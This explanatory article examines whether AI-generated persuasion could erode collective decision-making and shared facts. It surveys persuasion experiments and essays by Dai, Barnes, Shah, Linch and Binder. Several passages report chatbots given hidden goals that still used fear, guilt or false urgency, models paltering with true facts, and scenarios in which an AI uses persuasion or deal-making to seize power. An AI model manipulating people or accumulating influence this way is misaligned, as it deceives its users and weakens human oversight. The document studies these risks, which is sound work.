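# Could AI-Generated Persuasive Arguments Erode Collective Decision-Making and Shared Reality?

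## What would it mean for AI persuasion to damage shared reality?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, value or do. Software that recommends products and videos has influenced people's choices for years, but most current research concerns systems that write and hold conversations. One such system can argue for any position its operator picks, in separate conversations with millions of people at once. Some researchers fear that persuasion on this scale could radicalise individuals, stall or reverse moral progress, and leave societies without shared facts, while others doubt that people are so easily persuaded.

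Persuasion does not in itself harm a society. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early analysis of AI persuasion, points out that democratic elections depend on persuasion, and opens with a remark by US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia: "Persuade your fellow citizens it's a good idea and pass a law." A public that no argument could move would never correct its mistakes. If AI persuasion does damage, the damage must come from how it changes people's minds, or from what happens to the group when many people change their minds.

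### Language models as persuaders

A language model is an AI system that has learned to write and converse from very large amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that text passes through layers of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the output is wrong. The model learns to argue from patterns in its training text, not from rules that someone wrote. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of the research, notes that some of this text was written to persuade. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to give it particular behaviours, such as following instructions. A chatbot is a language model offered for conversation, and a frontier model is one of the most capable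 models available at a given time.

An operator can make a chatbot argue for a position by writing a few sentences of plain instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally never sees. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gave each model a stance on a British political issue and one of eight strategies. Some instructions asked for plenty of facts and evidence, others for stories, or for questions about the user's own views before any argument. The simplest only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The operator can switch the model to the other side with one more sentence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had the same model argue for a policy with some participants and against it with others.

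Many definitions of persuasion require an intention, but philosophers dispute whether a language model can intend anything. Burtell and Woodside drop this requirement and define AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, even if its designers never planned it.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Research on AI mostly uses "persuasion" for both legitimate and illegitimate influence, then distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence that is open about its aim, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or degrades it, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the evidence. Jones and Bergen also distinguish the two by the listener's reaction, since someone persuaded by good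 reasons understands how the belief changed and stands by it, whereas someone who discovers a manipulation feels "played".

Philosophers have not agreed on a more precise definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main proposals by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes cases that are awkward for each. The first account, understood as hidden influence, covers subliminal advertising but not nagging, which its victims notice. The trickery account covers Iago, who fills Othello with unfounded suspicion, but not nagging, while the pressure account covers nagging but not Iago.

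The hardest cases contain no false statements. An adviser who says only true and relevant things still chooses which to say, in what order and in what tone. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) call this paltering, the use of truthful statements to mislead. They told a chatbot to make conspiracy theories more believable using only accurate information, and it still had some success. It could stress suggestive facts, omit context, or combine true claims to imply something false.

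*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how models select and present facts. The researchers wrote 160 imaginary decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each model summarised the same six facts twice, once as a neutral adviser and once for an institution that wanted a particular answer. The institution's preference mainly affected the wording, where the researchers counted changes such as writing "just $8,900" for a maximum of $8,900. Facts that supported the preferred answer also appeared earlier, but the models included nearly the same facts in both summaries.

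A selective summary can be manipulative even though some selection is unavoidable. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out through the closing doors. The comparison doesn't show when selection is wrong. A better guide is what the listener knows and who else gets to speak. A jury can allow for a barrister's choice of facts because everyone knows which side the barrister is on and the opposing barrister speaks next. If either condition is missing, the same true sentences start to mislead. On this view, a one-sided case may be fair from a chatbot that carries a campaign's name and manipulative from one that the user takes for a neutral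 assistant, even if the two transcripts are identical.

Experiments seldom separate persuasion by sound reasons from manipulation, because they record how far a participant's answer moves and not why. A shift from 40 to 55 on a scale looks the same whether a sound reason or a scare caused it. Real conversations contain both kinds of influence, so the effects that researchers report combine them. Akbulut and colleagues set out to study manipulation but named their outcome "persuasive efficacy", since either process could have produced it. Separately, they had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Such cues appeared in 8.8% of the chatbot's responses even when its instructions gave it a hidden goal but forbade it to deceive.

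### What a group needs in order to decide

When a town decides whether to replace an old bridge, its residents form views, partly from crossing the bridge and partly from what they read. They exchange reasons at meetings and in the local paper, and they combine their judgments in a vote. If the decision turns out badly, they have to notice and correct it. Collective decision-making, in a town or a country, needs all four steps, and any of them can fail while the others still work.

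Manipulation does harm by interfering with what people need to form their own views, which is relevant information and a fair chance to weigh it. Exchanging reasons also requires participants to be roughly who they appear to be. Burtell and Woodside observe that people already misjudge how common an opinion is and tend to drift towards what they think others believe, so a crowd of automated letter-writers could shift the town's views without making a single good argument. Sincerity matters too in the view of the political theorist Keith Dowding, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He proposes that persuaders in an ideal deliberative democracy appeal only to reasons they accept themselves. A chatbot that argues either side on request does not meet that standard in any ordinary sense, although the people who deploy it could if they limited it to arguments they believe.

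Combining people's judgments works best when those judgments are partly independent. If a thousand residents all consult the same chatbot before voting, their votes contain less information than a thousand independent votes would. To correct its mistakes, a group also needs an account of what happened that both winners and losers accept.

### Shared factual ground

Shared factual ground is the set of facts that people accept, and know others accept, even when they disagree about what to do. "Shared reality" and "consensus reality" are looser names for it. In the town, it might include the age of the bridge, the weight limit for lorries, and the rust that last year's inspection found in two of the main beams. Both camps can then use the rust in their arguments. Knowing what others accept matters because if every resident privately believes the inspection report, but each camp thinks the other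 dismisses it as a hoax, nobody will bother to appeal to it.

Many disagreements leave this common ground intact. Two residents may agree about the rust but disagree about whether a safer bridge is worth a higher tax, which is a question of values that no inspection could settle. If they disagree about whether the rust has weakened the beams, that is a question of fact, which an engineer can in principle resolve. But if one of them thinks a construction firm is paying the inspector, they disagree about whom to trust, and a second inspection won't help unless both accept the second inspector.

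Disagreement about trust is probably the most damaging of these, because few people can test steel, a vaccine or a budget forecast for themselves, so they judge claims by their source. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research in which a message's impact depended on how expert, trustworthy and likeable its source seemed.

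Persuasive AI could therefore do harm in quite different ways. A campaign might convince the whole town that a sound bridge is about to collapse. The residents would still share a belief, but a false one, and they would make a bad decision together. Chatbots might instead convince different neighbourhoods of incompatible things. Or nobody's opinion of the bridge might change, but people might come to suspect that any report, or any letter in the newspaper, is machine-made advocacy. A study that counts changed minds would find no effect in that town, even though its residents could no longer settle a question by evidence. AI persuasion can also help. Jones and colleagues cite work in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which presumably gives people more facts in common.

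### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the evidence on the strength of AI persuasion comes from randomised experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) used a typical design. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, or to a chat with an AI about a non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rated the stance again, and months later the researchers invited them back to answer the same questions.

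Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. Without it, the people who chose to discuss politics with a chatbot might be the ones who are easiest to sway. The control conversation accounts for changes in answers that would happen without persuasion, because people think harder the second time or guess what the researchers hope to see. The design doesn't measure how persuasion affects people as a group, since each participant talks to the chatbot alone and nobody records what happens when they go home and talk to their neighbours.

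In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control participants read cards that leaned towards one side, much as the chatbot did. The results therefore measure how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided reading does, and are not comparable with figures from studies that used a neutral chat as the control.

An invented example gives the arithmetic. Average agreement rises from 40 to 50 in the group that talked with the persuasive chatbot, and from 40 to 41 in the control group. The effect is the difference between the two changes:

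(50 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 9 percentage points

In practice, researchers adjust for the starting scores statistically, which gives much the same result, and they report a range of uncertainty, such as 7 to 11 points. To compare studies that use different scales, they may divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 30 points, an effect of 9 points is 0.3 standard deviations.

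A 9-point shift does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. Suppose that the treated group has 100 members, of whom 80 are mild opponents at 45 and 20 are firm opponents at 20. Their average is 40. It can reach 50 in very different ways:

| What the conversation does | Scores afterwards | Average | People now above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings everyone to the midpoint | 100 people at 50 | 50 | 0 |
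| Wins over only the firm opponents | 20 at 70, 80 still at 45 | 50 | 20 |
| Nudges only the mild opponents | 80 at 57.5, 20 still at 20 | 50 | 80 |

Predicting a referendum requires the last column, but someone worried about extremism may care more about a move from 70 to 95, which doesn't cross the midpoint. Some studies therefore report switching separately. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted how many initial opponents ended up in support, and Akbulut and colleagues distinguished a "flip" across the midpoint from a "strengthening" such as 60 to 90.

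The follow-up helps distinguish a lasting change of mind from a momentary answer. If the 9-point effect has shrunk to 3 points by then, a third of it has lasted, assuming the participants who returned resemble those who did not. The follow-up came after one month in the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, and after five to ten months for the attitude questions in 2026. Some researchers also test whether people act. Akbulut and colleagues invited participants in the policy experiments to sign a petition and to donate part of their payment to a civic group. Participants learned only afterwards that the group did not exist.

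## Who made the argument, and how does it run?

No single text contains the whole argument that persuasive AI will damage collective decision-making. Its parts come from essays and comment threads, many of them on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. The writers borrow from one another but disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Put together, the argument has five premises:

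1. AI can argue effectively for any conclusion.
2. Its skill does not depend on whether the conclusion is true or good.
3. Its arguments reach many people in ordinary life.
4. The changes in individual minds add up to worse group decisions, or people defend themselves by no longer listening to arguments.
5. Institutions such as courts, newspapers and election authorities do not adapt in time.

Premises 1 and 2 sound alike but differ, because an AI could argue well for any conclusion and still be more persuasive when the conclusion is true. If both sides of a dispute had such an AI, the side that was right would tend to win, and better AI persuaders would improve public debate. The pessimistic argument therefore needs premise 2 as well.

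The three harms need different premises, and the loss of shared facts can happen in two ways:

| Harm | Premises it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Radicalised individuals | 1 and 2 for extreme conclusions, a weak form of 3, and 5 | A few people can do great damage, so the arguments need to reach only those who are open to them. Nothing has to add up across a group. |
| Derailed moral progress | 1 and 2 for moral conclusions, 3, either half of 4, and 5 | Many people must adopt worse values, or stop listening to the moral arguments that might improve them. |
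| Lost shared facts through persuasion | 1 and 2 for factual conclusions, 3, the first half of 4, and 5 | Each camp hears a convincing case for its own version of events. |
| Lost shared facts through distrust | The second half of 4, and 5 | People only have to believe that premises 1 to 3 are true. |

Because distrust can spread even if AI persuades nobody, evidence that AI changes few minds counts mainly against the other harms.

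An argument with five premises is easy to overrate. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But the premises aren't independent. If AI arguments reached most of the population, institutions would have more to cope with but also more reason to respond quickly, so the right figure could be higher or lower.

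### A machine that argues for anything

The scenario behind premises 1 and 2 comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital cash that preceded Bitcoin. He imagined a system in which the user enters a conclusion, which can be a moral one, and the audience to convince. The system returns the most convincing arguments for that audience, whether or not the conclusion is true. Dai thought that people then couldn't join any discussion, even offline, without "risking their object-level values being hijacked". Object-level values are the particular things that someone cares about, such as animal welfare or national independence. Dai's fear is partly about value corruption, a change in people's values that they would reject after careful reflection.

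Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Persuasion Tools* (2020) opens with Dai's passage and discusses the technology that might lead to such a world. He wrote it at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and labelled it speculation. Most of the tools he had in mind already existed in a weak form: software that tests which campaign message works, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and coaching programs that tell a human persuader what to say next.

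He expected such tools to improve faster than people could learn to resist them. Propagandists used to work from slow and noisy signals, such as an election result, and the public had years to learn their tricks. A system that holds millions of conversations can find out within days which approach works on which kind of person. He also expected unequal access. Large ideological movements have more money and data, so they would build better tools and use them to grow further, which might leave the world with fewer, stronger ideologies. One reader replied that the number of ideologies needn't fall, but each might become harder to leave, and that alone would harm honest debate.

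Kokotajlo's forecast was much milder than Dai's image suggests. He thought progress would be slow and defences would improve too, and predicted "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". Collective epistemology here means a society's ability to work out what is true. Even a modest decline worried him, because a society that reasons worse will be worse at noticing every other problem. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools mattered more than the usual worries about AI.

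He considered the hopeful possibility that the truth would win if every side had a powerful argument machine, but found it unlikely because nothing similar seemed to have happened in two decades of widespread internet use. This is weak evidence, because the internet let almost everyone publish without giving everyone a skilled advocate.

Dai asked Kokotajlo in the comments what the improving defences would be. Dai could think of only two for the long run: AI that can tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones and filter out the latter, or a retreat into a bubble of trusted people and machines. Kokotajlo largely agreed about the long run but hoped for more in the short term, for instance from structured debate and reference works like Wikipedia. They disagree about premise 5, whether institutions can adapt in time.

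### Obedient AI and confused people

Beth Barnes gave the fullest early version of the argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. Barnes later founded METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Barnes expects AI to become better at persuading people than at telling them the truth, because persuasion is easier to train. A developer can pay people to chat with a system and then ask them what they think. Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would pay for 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations to learn from. Teaching a system to explain things correctly is harder, because experts have to check the explanations. Dai commented that the gap is probably widest in philosophy. Asking people whether a philosophical argument convinced them is as easy as in any other subject, but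 nobody knows how to check whether the argument was right. Much the same seems true of ethics, so moral conclusions look especially vulnerable to persuasive but wrong arguments.

This can happen even if nobody wants a manipulative system. Barnes argued that developers who reward whatever their customers approve of will tend to get AI that tells people what they want to hear and confirms the mistakes they already make.

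She described three kinds of persuasive AI precisely enough that someone could later check whether they had arrived:

- **A highly competent persuader.** People know that it may lie to them and fake its evidence. After talking to it for as long as they like, half of them still trust it above every other source for the next few days.
- **A companion.** After some months, half of its users have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.
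- **An assistant.** It is so reliable on matters that people can check that half of them also turn to it on matters they can't check, and let it summarise the news for them.

Barnes estimated a 15% chance that the highly competent persuader would become feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and a 30% chance each for the companion and the assistant. She called these "very made-up numbers". The assistant seems the most relevant to shared facts because it could influence what people believe without charm or deceit. If it is right often enough about everyday matters such as train times, people may stop checking what it tells them about a war.

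Barnes then explained how individual persuasion could harm a whole society. Ideologies already compete for followers, and those that push their followers to recruit others tend to grow. Their growth is limited because beliefs change as they pass from person to person and from parents to children, and because ideas that fit the facts badly are at some disadvantage. Persuasive AI would weaken both limits. People would also fear that a rival group's AI might win over their children, so they would let the children hear only approved material. In the extreme case, society splits into sealed groups that can't reason together, or a single authority controls what everybody hears. Either way, moral progress stops because no group hears the arguments that might correct its views.

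A commenter thought Barnes had concentrated on exotic cases, such as people falling in love with chatbots. Even if AI only made censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubled the effect of ordinary propaganda, the commenter argued, the ideologies with the best technology would still gain ground.

Barnes admits at the top of the essay that she spent too long on whether persuasive AI would arrive before AI that seeks power for itself. She suggests that the bigger risk may be that developers solve alignment in the narrow sense, where an AI does what its user wants, while people are still not "philosophically competent". Philosophical competence is roughly the ability to tell which arguments should change one's mind about deep questions.

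Dai gave an example that fits this worry. People often gain status by being loyal to a cause, so a man might ask his AI to help him have more faith in it. The AI does so without deceiving or disobeying him, but a good argument against the cause can no longer persuade him. Barnes thinks making AI truthful would not fully solve the problem, because whoever decides what counts as truthful may build today's mistakes into the system.

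She was fairly sceptical that persuasion as it then existed had much effect. Canvassing in the United States seemed to have small effects, only about 5% of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and studies of propaganda found shifts of one or two percentage points in vote share. She also suspected that people who warn of a general decline in reasoning are usually wrong. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thought such a decline was already under way. Longer contact might make persuasion more effective, since a canvasser has a few minutes at the door, whereas an AI companion or assistant could talk to someone every day for years. If its influence is better compared to a spouse's, we can learn little about it from the small effects of leaflets and canvassing.

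### Shah's invented numbers

Barnes guessed that AI persuasion was about ten times smaller as a threat than a failure of alignment, but she did not calculate the figure. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, did show his arithmetic, in a comment thread under a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Dai had asked him to compare scenarios such as AI persuasion with a failure of "intent alignment", which means getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. Shah replied that he had no real numbers but could make up "some very fake" ones. He compared how much good one extra piece of work would do on each problem:

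- Alignment is 100 times as likely to be an existential problem at all, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.
- A piece of alignment work done now is 10 times as likely to be aimed at the right problem, because people know so little about what future persuasive AI will be like.
- A piece of alignment work is 10 times as hard to produce.

100 × 10 ÷ 10 = 100

On these numbers, alignment work does about 100 times as much good as work on persuasion. The two tens cancel, so the whole result comes from the assumption that alignment is 100 times as likely to be an existential problem. Dai put that ratio between 1 and 5, which in the same formula would make alignment work only 1 to 5 times as valuable.

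Dai pointed out that if the existential risk from alignment failure were 10%, Shah's factor of 100 would put the risk from AI persuasion at just 1 in 1,000. Shah accepted that figure and defended it. He argued that for AI persuasion to be an existential catastrophe, people would have to use AI for aggressive persuasion, defences would have to fail or go unused, and the result would have to be bad enough to ruin humanity's future. He also estimated that a few more conversations like this would turn up 10 to 300 other risks that sounded just as plausible, and they couldn't all be likely. Finally, he argued that a society that let AI persuasion get out of hand would probably be bad at coordinating in general, so something else would ruin it anyway.

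That last reason depends on how Shah defined the risk. He counted only futures in which a catastrophe occurs and solving AI persuasion, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented it, so AI persuasion could wreck public debate in many futures and still get a tiny estimate. He also treated the risks as mutually exclusive, which sets a low limit on each, but they overlap whenever a catastrophe needs two failures at once. If persuasive AI were ruinous only where institutions are weak, fixing either one would prevent the same catastrophe, and it would count under both headings.

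Before he started, Shah wrote that if the result favoured persuasion, he would probably distrust the numbers rather than change his mind. So his figure of 100 is best read as a summary of what he already believed. It also doesn't measure radicalisation, stalled moral progress or the loss of shared facts, all of which could be serious without ending civilisation.

### Superhuman persuasion without tricks

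A more recent restatement came from the research organisation Forethought in December 2026. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI persuasion is already within the human range and could soon go well beyond the best human persuaders. Such persuasion would help an AI seize power, but Linch thinks it could be catastrophic even without a takeover. People might come to believe false things just when they have to manage the arrival of superhuman AI, or they might settle on preferences they would have dropped after better reflection.

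Linch's definition of persuasion covers more than Dai's argument machine. It includes lying, long relationships, and changing what people think others will do. For example, a general who expects all the other generals to support a coup may join it, which helps make the expectation true. The broader definition makes premise 1 easier to satisfy, because an AI that is mediocre at argument may still be good at another form of persuasion. It also makes short laboratory conversations a poorer guide to how persuasive AI is. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch had earlier placed AI between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in this broad sense, although AI beats experts in experiments.

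Linch also uses "superhuman" in a modest sense, to mean an AI that is substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, China's first premier under Communist rule. The worry therefore doesn't depend on hypnosis, or on strings of words that hijack a brain the way malicious code hijacks a computer. But Linch has become somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion will come before AI research is fully automated.

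Damon Binder's *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) goes further, with an argument that doesn't rely on manipulation. Binder argues that the easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them true evidence for it. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and itself or its operator. Honest persuasion therefore sets a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become, and Binder expects that bound to be well above human level.

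His example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate before he became president. The position carried almost no formal power, and the two previous leaders had lost their Senate seats. Seniority largely determined committee assignments, and many senators had seats they didn't much want. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. He persuaded senators to swap, learned who needed campaign money and who needed to be seen voting a certain way, and gained influence from each deal. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they dealt with him because they benefited.

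An AI could do the same among far more people. Each person might prefer that the AI not become so powerful, but anyone who refuses a deal loses the benefit and hardly slows the AI down, so everyone accepts. Competition between AI systems might limit this, just as competition between traders in a financial market reduces their profits. Binder doubts that the competition would stay even, because a system that finds slightly better deals can use the gains to find more.

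This is a good argument that honest persuasion can be dangerous, but it supports a different first premise from Dai's. An appeal to someone's real interests works only for actions that benefit that person, not for every conclusion. The persuader also needs something to offer. Johnson could rearrange committee seats, but a chatbot arguing about immigration policy usually has nothing to trade. Binder's most useful addition is to premise 4, where he shows that a group can end up worse off even though every member heard true statements and chose sensibly.

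### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

Some sceptics think that persuasion has a fairly low ceiling, since social life is noisy and people resist those who try to move them. If so, persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses, which a careful child can play as well as any computer, than to chess, which rewards skill far beyond the human level. The sceptics point out that famous politicians seldom repeat their success under different conditions, and that sales depend heavily on finding the right customers and trying many times. This seems more convincing for mass persuasion than for private conversation. A speech has to suit millions of people, but a chatbot can give each of them a different case and make as many attempts as its operator will pay for.

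Barnes also expects few easy ways to change what people do in a short conversation with someone they don't trust, because ancestors whom strangers could easily manipulate would have fared badly. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay from the same online community, argues that superhuman mathematics should arrive much earlier than superhuman persuasion, because evolution shaped humans to persuade one another but hardly shaped them to do mathematics. But a skill that evolution has shaped can still be far from its maximum. Humans have been running for a very long time, for example, and a bicycle is still faster. Defences against strangers also may not help much against an assistant that someone has relied on for years.

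*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on this point. In its experiments, AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, but experts who had trained with a coaching tool could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from supplying more information faster, and AI has not yet demonstrated a new kind of argument. An advantage in quantity can be large, but it is limited by how much people will read.

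Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, notes that people can inspect an argument and reject it. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that they can also ignore it. AIs can win a debate with you, he writes, but they "can't make you listen". Participants in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, and he suspects that many of them don't hold their views very strongly. A voter who deletes a campaign's text message unread won't be persuaded by it, however good its argument is. On this view, better models will matter less than the persuasion studies suggest, because attention is scarce and arguing well doesn't secure it.

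The objection is strong for unwanted messages but weaker when people start the conversation themselves. Someone who ignores every political advertisement may still ask a chatbot which candidate has the better housing plan. Binder's honest persuader is also hard to turn away because it is useful. A person who throws away a leaflet loses nothing, but a person who gives up an assistant loses its help in finding better jobs and cheaper insurance.

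Another reply is that a persuader can succeed even if a great many people refuse him. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a friend's objection that societies, unlike computers, notice an attack and push back. The essay answers that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon still gained enormous power, so an AI only slightly better than they were could do it too, perhaps by backing many human candidates and dropping those who fail. Their careers show that a persuader can change a country's history without convincing most of the people who hear him. But it's hard to tell from these examples how much persuasion contributed, because the men also had organisations, armed followers and a country in crisis, and many others with similar ambitions failed.

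Refusing to listen to arguments can also harm the group even when it protects individuals from a misleading chatbot, because those people won't listen to a neighbour who has found a real crack in a bridge either.

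## How persuasive is AI in experiments, and why?

The argument's first premise is that AI can argue effectively for any conclusion. Until spring 2025, the evidence for this was modest, because AI seemed only about as persuasive as ordinary people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI directly with human persuaders. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

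The studies behind this average varied widely. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation. The format probably matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved participants who read it by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more than the message did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the *Levers* study had 76,977 participants and could measure such a difference more precisely.

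### Campaign advertisements and real elections

Newer models do better against human campaigning. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the first, some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the tuition rates that state colleges charge local residents. Others discussed the question with a chatbot that took the same side. Compared with an unrelated video, the advertisement raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. (These figures count supporters, not points of average agreement.)

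The second issue was the minimum wage, where a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers therefore estimated the advertisement's effect from their own earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjusted effect was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The earlier study had used an older model and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, which suggests that the models have improved. But a chatbot in the new experiment typically wrote 614 words, several times what anyone can say in a minute. The comparison therefore can't show whether AI makes better arguments, though it does indicate what a campaign might gain by replacing an advertisement with a chatbot, if people were willing to talk to it.

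*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots around three real elections. Each participant talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, and rated the candidates against each other on a 0–100 scale before and afterwards. People who talked to opposing chatbots ended up 2.9 points apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions. If the two were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries.

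Chatbots shifted voters who opposed their candidate more than they shifted voters overall. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The chatbots were persuasive even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

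The American effect may have been smaller because voters had already heard so much about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found voters easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. Another experiment by Lin and colleagues, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation, since few people had probably thought about the issue for long. Among the 193 participants without strong views, those who talked to a chatbot in favour of the measure were 22.7 points more supportive afterwards than those who talked to one against it. If unfamiliarity is the reason, AI persuasion should be most effective on new questions, before people have heard the arguments from anyone else.

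### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

Matching the persuasiveness of an average online worker, or beating that of a short video, is a fairly low standard. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who had practised persuasion for years and had good reason to try hard. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with a neutral chat.

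| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four elimination rounds that began with 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week to prepare | 6.9 | 5.9 |
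| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by voting on which positions they expected to argue best. The four best debaters won prizes of up to £1,000, and each debater earned a bonus for every conversation, based on how close their results came to the AI's.

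AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than AI, and the highest was a debater's, at 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. These individual estimates are rough because debaters held only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, and the researchers' method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if humans and AI had been equally persuasive.

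The format favoured AI in some respects. Everyone had to type, nobody could paste in text prepared beforehand, and the humans couldn't start a reply while waiting for their partner. Nor could they use voice and manner, which may help a canvasser on a doorstep. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the results don't show that AI would out-persuade someone's doctor or closest friend.

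### How much remains months later

A month after the *Levers* conversations, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect on American voters lasted a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the policy experiments to rate the issues again, and 2,782 did, a median of 10 months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up.

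Most of the effect disappears, but the remaining 1.9 points are probably a real change of opinion, because people are unlikely to still be giving an answer just to please an experimenter most of a year later. How much the decay matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that reaches voters two days before an election loses very little of the effect. Someone who hopes to change a society's values, or its beliefs about the past, would need to repeat the conversation, and these experiments don't show whether repeated conversations add up or only restore what has faded.

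### What makes one model more persuasive than another

*Levers* examined which features of a chatbot affect how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political positions and varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information they had about the user.

| Change | Gain in percentage points | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 (predicted) | 10.6 |
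| Selecting the most persuasive replies, in openly available models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, in the leading companies' models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Tailoring to the individual user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Size helps, but each further gain costs ten times as much as the one before. If a developer multiplies the computing power by *k*, the fitted line predicts

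gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(*k*) percentage points

A hundredfold increase would therefore add only about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the post-training. So a routine update could make a model more persuasive without making it larger.

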